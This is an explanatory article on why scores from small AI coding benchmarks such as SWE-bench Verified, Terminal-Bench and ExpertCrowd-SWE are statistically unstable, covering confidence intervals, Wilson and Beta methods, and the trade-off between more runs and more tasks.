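# Unstable results on small software-engineering benchmarks and the case for larger evaluation sets

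## What small coding benchmarks measure and why they are small

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems, called tasks, that researchers use to measure how well an AI system writes or repairs software. Each task comes with tests, which are small programs that check whether a solution works. The system being tested is usually an agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools, manages its context and calls it in a loop. A run is one attempt by the agent at every task. The agent's pass rate is the share of tasks it solves, averaged over runs if there are several. Developers put pass rates in their release announcements, and other people use them to decide which system is better.

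Many of these benchmarks contain between 50 and 500 tasks. At that size, a good part of a score can depend on luck in which tasks are in the set and how the agent happened to behave on them.

### One issue, from report to grade

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the public history of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. When a user reports a bug (an issue) and a maintainer later accepts a fix (a pull request), the record often includes everything a task needs: a description of the problem, the code before the fix, and the tests submitted with the fix.

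OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a bug in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, as an example of a good task. A user reported that the function kernS, which reads a formula from text, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives the text of this report and a copy of the code from before the repair, but it does not see the tests. It can search the files, read the function, run the failing line to reproduce the crash, and edit the code. It then submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

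A program grades the patch automatically by applying it and running two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it; here the pull request added a line checking that kernS now returns 2*x/(x-1). The pass-to-pass tests passed before the repair and must still pass, to catch patches that fix one bug but introduce another. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, so an agent that fails a single test scores zero, the same as an agent that changes nothing.

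Each issue is scored as either solved or unsolved, so it is worth 0.2 percentage points of the pass rate in a set of 500 tasks and 2 points in a set of 50. The score depends on the agent's scaffold as well as its model. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one 300-task set with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

Other benchmarks use the same structure with different kinds of tasks. In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line, where it compiles programs, configures systems or trains models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of such a task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed software environment), a set of tests, and a reference solution that proves the task is possible.

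A few benchmarks give partial credit. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) splits each task into criteria whose weights add up to 1, and a run earns the weights of the criteria it meets. If the change fails a condition that the task's author marked as essential, the score is capped, for instance at 0.60. If it breaks a ground rule, such as by altering the project's own tests, the score is zero. The paper uses partial credit to distinguish models that would all have similar scores near the bottom under pass-or-fail grading. Four of its seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, but with partial credit their scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%.

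### How large the sets are

| Benchmark | Tasks | Origin of the tasks | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | Subset of Verified | Little sign of recent use |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | Hand-written terminal tasks | Replaced by newer versions, but still in some research |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | Engineers' own change requests | New |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Original tasks across 91 repositories | In active use |
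| HumanEval | 164 | Short, self-contained Python functions | Mostly of historical interest |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Simpler issues from SWE-bench | Still on the official site |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Issues that passed human screening | In use, but losing ground |
| SWE-bench (full) | 2,294 | GitHub issues from 12 Python projects | Still on the official site |

SWE-bench's own site still carries leaderboards for the full set, Verified and Lite. For some time every developer quoted a Verified score, but now only some do. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting it in February. Anthropic continued to report it, and a June table in R&D World (2026) gives the company's Mythos 5 model 95.5% and its Fable 5 model 95.0%. The model developer Ornith (2026) reported it in August, next to DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench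 2.1. In late November, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) had Terminal-Bench 4.1 in its main results table and no Verified score. Anthropic's two figures also show how few of a benchmark's tasks may still distinguish one model from another. At 95% on 500 tasks, an agent fails about 25, and a half-point difference between two models is two or three tasks.

Terminal-Bench has shrunk as it has become harder. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* counts 80 tasks in the first version, 89 in versions 2.0 and 2.1, 74 in version 3.0 and 66 in version 4.0, released in August 2026. The decline is partly due to policy, as the maintainers removed eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because every model in the latest generation solved them five times out of five.

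Evaluators may also run fewer tasks than a benchmark contains. According to its methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, while OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Research on scaffolds uses far fewer tasks. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), for example, used 20 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) used only ten tasks, with 640 runs across eight agents, or eight attempts per agent at each task.

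### Why the sets stay small

GitHub has many issues, but few make usable benchmark tasks. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests, then discarded any that would not install or had no test that went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. OpenAI then paid 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of these. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, so the 500 in SWE-bench Verified are nearly all that passed.

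Writing tasks from scratch takes even longer. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, an engineer drafts a change request and a grading plan and waits for approval. The engineer then builds the environment, writes a solution and a grader, and runs a strong model on the task five times before a senior engineer reviews it. The typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Thirty-nine engineers took part, and the 100 tasks that Vrdoljak and colleagues kept came from 17 of them.

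Running the tasks also takes time and money. In the same study, the median attempt at one task lasted between 36 and 100 minutes, depending on the model. At Claude Opus 5.5's median of 80 minutes, five runs over 100 tasks take roughly 670 hours of machine time, though many attempts can run in parallel. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) added up the published records for two agents on DeepSWE, at four runs each, and got 898 scored attempts and $3,063.63. At the same price per attempt, that comparison on a set as large as the full SWE-bench would cost about $63,000. A single run of Verified Mini's 50 tasks has cost from about $4 to about $1,790, according to *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the leaderboard page of Princeton University's HAL project.

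Cost matters most to people who evaluate often. A developer who changes an agent's instructions every day cannot spend thousands of dollars to learn whether each change helped. Conn designed an eight-task set for such developers, and 13 evaluations on it cost $27.86 in total. SWE-bench's page says Lite was also meant to lower costs and speed up iteration. Its selection excluded every issue whose fix changed more than one file, so a cheap subset may be easier than the full benchmark as well as smaller. Sources disagree about how Mini's 50 tasks were selected. HAL's page calls them random, while EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Verified_mini* describes them as carefully matched to the full set's difficulty, and the two methods require different error estimates.

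The remaining reason these benchmarks are small is that designers want unpublished problems, since public tasks and solutions can end up in the next model's training data. This rules out the only source that supplies tasks by the thousand. Specific Labs built its ten tasks from private code it licensed from companies. Vrdoljak and colleagues released 24 of their 100 tasks and kept the rest private.

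### Five statistical terms and one coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out whether it is fair, and gets 58 heads. The best estimate of the coin's rate of heads is 58%, but another 100 tosses would probably give a different count. The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate like this and the true rate. For a share p in n independent tosses it is

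√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tosses.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. The interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives 48% to 68%. This range includes 50%, so these tosses do not rule out a fair coin.

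The *effect size* is how far the coin is from fair. The estimate from these tosses is 8 percentage points. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, if the coin were fair. For 58 heads it is about 13%. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, so this result is not significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the coin is fair.

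*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses will produce a significant result only about 46% of the time, and 400 tosses about 98% of the time. A non-significant result from 100 tosses is therefore weak evidence that the coin is fair.

In a benchmark, each task is like a coin toss, and solving it is like getting heads. The comparison is imperfect because tasks differ in difficulty and an agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, but the orders of magnitude still apply.

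### Where small numbers do damage

A 2026 study of code revision named the concern about sets of this size, and it covers rankings, effect sizes and calibration.

An agent's rank can change from one run to the next even if the agent stays the same. On HAL's leaderboard for Verified Mini, the third-place agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.1, has a score of 61%, the average of one run at 54% and another at 68%. The better run alone would have tied it for second place, and the worse one would have dropped it into a group of three agents further down. Larger sets with repeated runs have a similar problem when the leaders are close. Vrdoljak and colleagues found the top four models on DeepSWE within 0.9 points of one another, which is the value of one of the benchmark's 113 tasks.

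A measured effect size may not hold up on new tasks or new runs. Conn measured a gain of 5.9 points on a partial-credit score after revising his agent's instructions, but when he ran an unchanged baseline agent twice on the same eight tasks, the two scores differed by 5.6 points. He reports the gain as not significant. A less careful evaluator would have published it as an improvement, and low power makes such published gains too large on average. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, 100 tosses give a significant result in favour of heads only when at least 61 are heads, so anyone who detects the bias this way must overstate it.

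Calibration is the most fragile of the three. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate at every level, so that it solves about 80% of the tasks on which it states 80% confidence. The common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups tasks into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and success rate. If 100 tasks are spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has ten tasks, and a single task moves its bin's success rate by ten points. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would show sizeable gaps by chance, and these would not cancel out because a gap in either direction counts as error.

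All of this would be true even of a benchmark with flawless tasks that no model had ever seen. OpenAI dropped Verified over separate problems, namely faulty tests that reject correct solutions and models that had seen the solutions in training. These problems bias the scores, and adding more tasks with the same faults would make the scores more precise without removing the bias.

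## Putting an honest interval on one score

Suppose an agent solves 48 of the 50 tasks in a small benchmark, a pass rate of 96%. Before putting a confidence interval around that figure, we have to decide whether it describes only these 50 tasks or a broader kind of work, such as fixing bugs in Python projects. If it describes the broader kind of work, the 50 tasks are a sample, and another 50 would probably have produced a different score.

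### These exact tasks, or work like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, names each reading. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the questions in the set, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Only generalized accuracy involves task-sampling noise, the variation in a score that comes from which tasks are in the set. Benchmark accuracy treats the tasks as fixed, so the score varies only with the agent's behaviour on them (run-to-run noise).

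Sometimes the narrow claim is the right one. Wang (2025) gives two examples in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*: a driving-theory test whose questions are public, and a set of important open problems whose solutions are valuable in themselves. A company that tests agents on its own backlog of bugs is in much the same position, at least until the backlog changes.

The wider claim is also open to an objection in principle, because nobody drew the tasks at random. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are those that survived filtering and screening. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats random sampling as a supposition and describes the population behind a benchmark as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify a narrower interval. If the selection was not random, the score may be off by more than chance would explain, in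 which case the usual interval understates the uncertainty about similar work.

The case for the wider claim is that most readers of a coding score want to know how the agent will do on issues outside the benchmark. Wang argues that most evaluations must therefore count task-sampling noise, even if the model is consistent. In his example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. Neither ever changes an answer, so repeating the test always gives the same two-point gap. But on a new set of 100 questions, A's count would typically shift by about five, so the gap doesn't show that B is better in general.

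Wang criticises the published Terminal-Bench intervals because they reflect only the variation between runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so an agent scoring near 50% has a margin of about ten points either way once the interval also accounts for the choice of tasks. NIST points out, however, that the usual standard error makes the interval too wide if the claim concerns only the exact questions in the benchmark. Two models may differ significantly on those questions but not on the wider population of questions.

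*Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, discusses a model that passes 430 of 500 questions. The 95% interval, about 83% to 89%, describes how the model would do on more questions drawn in the same way. It does not support the claim that the model "has strong reasoning ability", which also depends on how it handles differently worded questions, other formats and real use. Likewise, a narrow interval on Python bug fixes is little evidence of how well an agent works in another language.

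### The standard error, starting from one task

For the wider claim, let p be the agent's true pass rate on the population of similar tasks. Each task scores 1 if the agent solves it and 0 otherwise.

The average result for one randomly drawn task is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, equals the average of the squared result minus p². Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent their variances add, and the number solved out of n has variance np(1 − p). The pass rate is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is the standard error used earlier for the coin:

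√(p(1 − p)/n).

In practice p is unknown, so evaluators substitute the observed pass rate. The normal 95% interval, which Miller recommends, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. With one run per task, the formula already includes run-to-run noise. It assumes that tasks are independent, which may not be true of tasks that share a repository.

For benchmarks with partial credit, Miller replaces p(1 − p) with the ordinary sample variance of the task scores. He notes that Meta's Llama 3 report applied the pass-or-fail formula to fractional scores as well, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

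| Tasks | Benchmark of that size | Standard error at 50% (points) | 95% half-width at 50% (points) | 95% half-width at 80% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 7.1 | 13.9 | 11.1 |
| 100 | ExpertCrowd-SWE | 5.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| 164 | HumanEval | 3.9 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | – | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 2,294 | SWE-bench (full) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

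The half-width is the distance from the score to either end of the interval. An agent that solves half the tasks in a 50-task set has an interval from about 36% to 64%. The table also helps in reading other people's results, since many come without an interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

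As with the coin, halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. At a score of 50%, going from 100 tasks to 400 cuts the half-width from 9.8 points to 4.9, and halving it again takes 1,600. A half-width of one point would require 9,604 tasks, more than four times the number in the full SWE-bench. The first few hundred tasks therefore narrow the interval the most, and each further point of precision takes many more tasks.

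### Where the normal interval breaks down

The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped curve. The approximation is good when n is large and p is near 50%. It is poor on a small set when p is near 0% or 100%, because the possible scores pile up against that limit and trail off on the other side, and a symmetrical interval cannot match that shape.

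For a score of 48 out of 50, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04/50), or 2.8 points, and the normal interval runs from 90.6% to 101.4%. The upper limit is impossible because a score can't exceed 100%. In any set of more than about 14 tasks, the normal interval extends past 100% whenever an agent fails between one and three of them.

Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values, but the lower end would still be too high. An agent with a true pass rate of 88% would solve at least 48 of 50 tasks about 5% of the time. A 95% interval normally excludes a rate only if a score this high would occur less than 2.5% of the time, so the interval should include 88%.

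The lower end is too high because the standard error is calculated from the observed score. A lucky agent gets a high score, which produces a small standard error. In the extreme case of a perfect score, the formula gives √(1 × 0/50) = 0 and an interval from 100% to 100%. An agent with a true rate of 95% has about an 8% chance of solving all 50 tasks, and whenever it does, the interval will exclude its true rate.

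### Wilson and Beta intervals for 48 out of 50

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, removes the problem by calculating the standard error from each candidate value θ for the true pass rate, rather than from the observed score. That standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The interval consists of every θ for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of θ.

Its two ends are the values of θ exactly 1.96 standard errors from the score. Writing p̂ for the observed pass rate and z for 1.96, they satisfy

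(p̂ − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/n.

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation in θ:

(n + z²)θ² − (2np̂ + z²)θ + np̂² = 0.

For a score of 48 out of 50, this equation is 53.84θ² − 99.84θ + 46.08 = 0, and its solutions are 86.5% and 98.9%. If the true rate is 86.5%, the standard error is 4.8 points, and 1.96 times that is about 9.5 points, the distance up to the observed 96%. If the true rate is 98.9%, the standard error is 1.5 points, and 1.96 times that is 2.9 points, the distance down to 96%. The interval therefore extends much further below the score than above it, as it should.

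The midpoint of a Wilson interval is the pass rate the agent would have had with about two extra successes and two extra failures. This keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and prevents it from shrinking to zero width. For a score of 50 out of 50, the interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true pass rate. The usual prior is flat, with every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each rate θ by the probability of the observed result at that rate, which for 48 successes and 2 failures is proportional to θ⁴⁸(1 − θ)². Rescaling the product so that the total probability is 1 gives a Beta distribution, whose two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one, here 49 and 3. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves an interval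 from 86.5% to 98.8%.

That is almost the same as Wilson's interval, but the interpretation is different. Given the flat prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside the Beta interval. The 95% in a confidence interval is how often the method's intervals would contain the true rate over many repeated samples. Both intervals take one line in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing: `binomtest(48, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")` and `beta(49, 3).interval(0.95)`.

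### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true pass rates uniformly from 0% to 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then calculated intervals by several methods and measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

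At 100 tasks, the normal interval's coverage was 92.5%, so it missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With true rates spread evenly, as in this simulation, an exact calculation gives average coverage of about 87% at 30 tasks, 77% at 10 and 50% at 3. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their intended coverage at every size.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of those two for a single pass rate. They advise against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing tasks from the observed results. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true pass rate too rarely, and after a perfect score they again have no width, because every redrawn set is perfect too. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For 48 of 50, it runs from 86.3% to 99.5%.

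The simulation may favor the Beta interval, because the true rates came from the same flat distribution that the interval uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing true rates from narrow ranges, for example around 83%. The Beta intervals were then too wide, though the excess shrank quickly as the number of tasks grew. Arawjo ran separate simulations for sets of 15 to 100 tasks, with pass rates from 2% to 98%. He also drew small subsets from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark's average as the truth. He too recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate, and he warns strongly against the bootstrap below 100 tasks.

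Not everyone puts the danger zone so high. Wang writes that the central limit theorem applies once n is above 100, and converts his results to p-values on that basis. He is mainly concerned with differences between two models, which are often small and so tend to lie well away from the limits of their range. For a single score, whether 100 tasks are enough depends heavily on the agent. Adding up the probabilities of every score whose interval contains the true rate gives the exact coverage:

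| True pass rate | Tasks | Normal interval's coverage | Wilson interval's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 94% | 94% |
| 50% | 100 | 94% | 94% |
| 95% | 50 | 92% | 96% |
| 95% | 100 | 88% | 97% |
| 98% | 50 | 64% | 92% |
| 98% | 100 | 87% | 95% |

For an agent near 50%, Wang's threshold is safe, and so is a lower one. For an agent at 95%, the normal interval does worse with 100 tasks than with 50, because scores come in whole tasks and coverage jumps as individual scores move in or out of range. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which the normal interval becomes reliable, because that size depends on the case and is hard to know in advance, and the table supports them. They also point out that the better methods are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large sets, so an evaluator does not need to find the threshold.

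With 500 tasks, the choice of formula matters little, but the interval can still cover a more than twofold difference in failure rate. Anthropic's Fable 5 has a reported score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. If that score came from one run on all 500 tasks, the normal interval is 93.1% to 96.9% and the Wilson interval is 92.7% to 96.6%. The Wilson interval corresponds to a failure rate of 3.4% to 7.3%, so the score is consistent with either an agent that fails on one similar task in 29 or one that fails on one in 14.

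## Choosing between more runs and more tasks

An evaluator can narrow the interval around a score by adding tasks or by rerunning the agent on the existing ones. Rerunning is often easier because good tasks are scarce. But extra runs reduce only run-to-run noise, and how much that helps depends on the agent, the tasks, and whether the evaluator is measuring one agent or comparing two.

### Two variances in one score

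Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent solves task i in a single run. The average of pᵢ over all similar tasks is the true pass rate p.

An attempt at task i scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. The *task variance* is the variance of pᵢ across tasks. It is large if the agent finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. The *run variance* is the variance of a single attempt's score, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), averaged over all tasks. It is large if the agent has a moderate chance of success on many tasks.

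With K runs per task, the evaluator averages the K results on each task, then averages over the n tasks. The first step divides the run variance by K but leaves the task variance alone, because all K attempts are at the same task. The second step divides both by n. Therefore

variance of the score = (task variance)/n + (run variance)/(nK),

and the standard error is the square root. Miller applied this decomposition to language-model evaluations in 2024.

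For pass-or-fail tasks, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), so with one run per task the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n. Extra runs can remove only the run variance from that total.

Consider two agents with a pass rate of 50%. One has an even chance of solving each task, so its task variance is zero and a second run is as informative as a second set of tasks. The other always solves the same half of the tasks, so a second run only repeats the first and the run variance is zero. A single run gives both agents the same interval and cannot show which kind of agent was tested.

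If the budget allows a fixed number of attempts and new tasks cost nothing, nK is fixed, so only the first term can shrink, which it does as n grows. The best design is then to attempt as many different tasks as possible, once each. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used the opposite design, running each system 52 times on one task. This shows how much an agent's output varies on that task, but not how the agent would do on another one.

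### When another run stops helping

In an example of Miller's, the probabilities pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the task variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. The table applies these values to a set of 100 tasks. It also gives the result for GPT-4.1, using variances that Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured on short programming problems. All figures are 95% half-widths in percentage points.

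| Runs per task | Even spread, 100 tasks | GPT-4.1, 100 tasks | Even spread, same number of attempts, each on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 8.5 | 0 |

For the evenly spread agent, a second run reduces the half-width by 1.8 points, while going from five runs to ten reduces it by only 0.5. The half-width stays above 5.7 points however many runs are added. Attempting 200 tasks once each gives a half-width of 6.9 points, and matching that with 100 tasks takes four runs, or twice as many attempts.

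Extra runs narrow the interval even less for GPT-4.1. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. A model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the problems, which left little run-to-run noise to remove. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one.

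These problems needed only one response each, and most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or word fragment), so a higher temperature would probably have increased the variance between runs.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of run-to-run noise. Suppose the evenly spread agent answers true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 it would always give the answer it had favored, so each pᵢ would become 0 or 1. The run variance would disappear, but the task variance would triple to 1/4. The half-width on 100 questions would be 9.8 points, and extra runs could not reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

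### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

Agents take many steps, so a small difference early in a run has more time to grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect using three open-weight models, each paired with two scaffolds and run at two temperatures, one of them 0. It ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories (complete records of an agent's attempt at a task).

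Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. The standard deviation, the scores' typical distance from their average, was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The model Devstral-2 at temperature 0 had the widest range, from 60.6% to 66.6%. Someone who ran it once, changed a line of the instructions, and ran it again could easily have reported a three-point improvement that came from chance.

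Temperature 0 did not make the agents repeatable, and it did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs. A model at temperature 0 should always pick the most probable token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can change which token that is. With one scaffold, the setting also lowered the score of the model DeepSWE-preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) from 31.4% to 20.4%.

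Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview with the same scaffold, the median position was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0, both near the start of the trajectory. In one example, a task from the Python web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one proposed to "search" for a class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put its new method in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

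For planning, they give a formula for the number of runs each agent needs:

K ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation of the whole-benchmark score from run to run, and Δ is the improvement to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. At the median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent and a one-point improvement takes 36. The one-point figure ranges from 8 runs at the lowest observed σ to 51 at the highest.

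σ is larger on smaller sets because there are fewer tasks to average out the noise. With the same mix of tasks, a 50-task set would have a σ of about 4.7 points, and detecting a two-point improvement would take about 88 runs. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports values of this order on 32 program-optimization tasks, with standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points across repeated runs of two agents. The two agents' published scores, from one run each, are only 2.0 points apart.

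The formula from Bjarnason and colleagues omits task variance. Their 36 runs would therefore detect a one-point improvement on these 500 tasks, but that improvement may not carry over to other issues. Their results can also be used to estimate how much uncertainty remains after repeated runs. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% with the second scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. One run has a total standard error of 2.1 points, and about half of the variance comes from the tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 4.2 points with one run and 3.1 with ten, and more runs cannot reduce it below 2.9.

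### Five runs on ExpertCrowd-SWE

Vrdoljak and colleagues published both kinds of interval for the same scores. They ran seven models five times on each of the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE, which gives partial credit. One model had no valid run on one task, leaving 3,495 scored runs.

| Model | Score (%) | Task-sampling interval | Run-to-run interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
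| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | ±4.3 | ±1.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | ±3.3 | ±1.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | ±3.7 | ±1.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | ±3.5 | ±1.2 |

The task-sampling interval is based on the standard error of the task averages, with each task averaged over five runs. It includes whatever run-to-run noise remains after that averaging. The run-to-run interval is based on how far apart the five runs' total scores on the whole benchmark were.

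In a task-by-task comparison, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points (95% interval −1.4 to 9.7), so the study did not establish which was better. Both were clearly ahead of Fable 5.1. Fable was 6.5 points ahead of Gemini (1.6 to 10.5), and Gemini was 6.5 points ahead of Qwen (3.0 to 11.0). The gaps among the last three models were 1.3 points or less, and all their intervals included zero.

### Mistaking run-to-run noise for the whole uncertainty

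The evidence favors Opus 5.5 on these exact 100 tasks, but the task-by-task comparison shows that GPT-6 Astra could plausibly come out ahead on another 100 tasks of the same kind. If the paper had reported only run-to-run intervals, like those published for Terminal-Bench, most readers would have concluded that Opus 5.5 is better at software engineering, because its range of 65.4% to 69.2% does not overlap with GPT-6 Astra's range of 62.2% to 65.2%.

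Zhou and colleagues simulated results for 99 problems and five runs, based on three of their models, and calculated 95% intervals from the run-to-run noise alone. Depending on the model, only 12% to 48% of those intervals contained the pass rate on the wider population of problems, instead of the intended 95%.

A related mistake is to treat every attempt as a separate task. Five runs on 99 problems make 495 attempts, and the usual formula with n = 495 gives a narrow interval. But five attempts at one problem are much less informative than one attempt at each of five different problems. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because the formula treats lasting differences in difficulty as run-to-run noise.

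Averaging each task's runs and then taking the standard error of the n averages avoids both mistakes. Intervals computed by resampling the tasks of a single run include run-to-run noise as well as task variation, because each resampled result came from one chance attempt. Liu and colleagues computed their intervals this way but describe them as covering task variation only.

Run-to-run intervals can also be unreliable themselves. Fable 5.1 has the smallest interval in the table, at ±0.4, yet its scores on individual tasks varied the most between runs, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Over 100 tasks and five runs, that much variation should give an interval of about ±1.5, so the five totals probably fell close together by luck. Wang simulated 100 coin-flip tasks with five runs each and estimated the run-to-run noise both from the five totals and from the results on each task.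 The estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the task results.

### Why comparing similar models is different

A task that is hard for one model is usually hard for another of similar ability. It lowers both scores and largely drops out of the gap between them. What remains is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two models' probabilities of success. Run-to-run noise does not cancel in this way, because each model's luck is independent of the other's. For models A and B,

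variance of the gap = (variance of pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B) across tasks)/n + (run variance of A + run variance of B)/(nK).

Wang measured run-to-run noise and task-sampling noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. For pairs with similar scores, run-to-run noise was usually larger. Wang's online results include SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a 731-task benchmark in the same style. The table gives standard errors in points for one run per task. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, so the parts themselves do not sum to the total.

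| Benchmark | Quantity | Total | From tasks | From runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One model's score | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gap between two models | 1.9 | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | One model's score | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Gap between two models | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

On Verified, unlimited runs would reduce the standard error of one score only from 2.2 points to 1.8, but they would reduce that of the gap between two scores from 1.9 to 0.22. Five runs would bring the gap's standard error down to about 0.9. A single run would need about 2,400 tasks to match that, so repeating a run reduces the gap's standard error almost as much as adding a new set of tasks of the same size.

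Wang describes two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. With one attempt per task, the gap between them on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each raised it to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging helped less on HumanEval, but it still roughly halved the noise.

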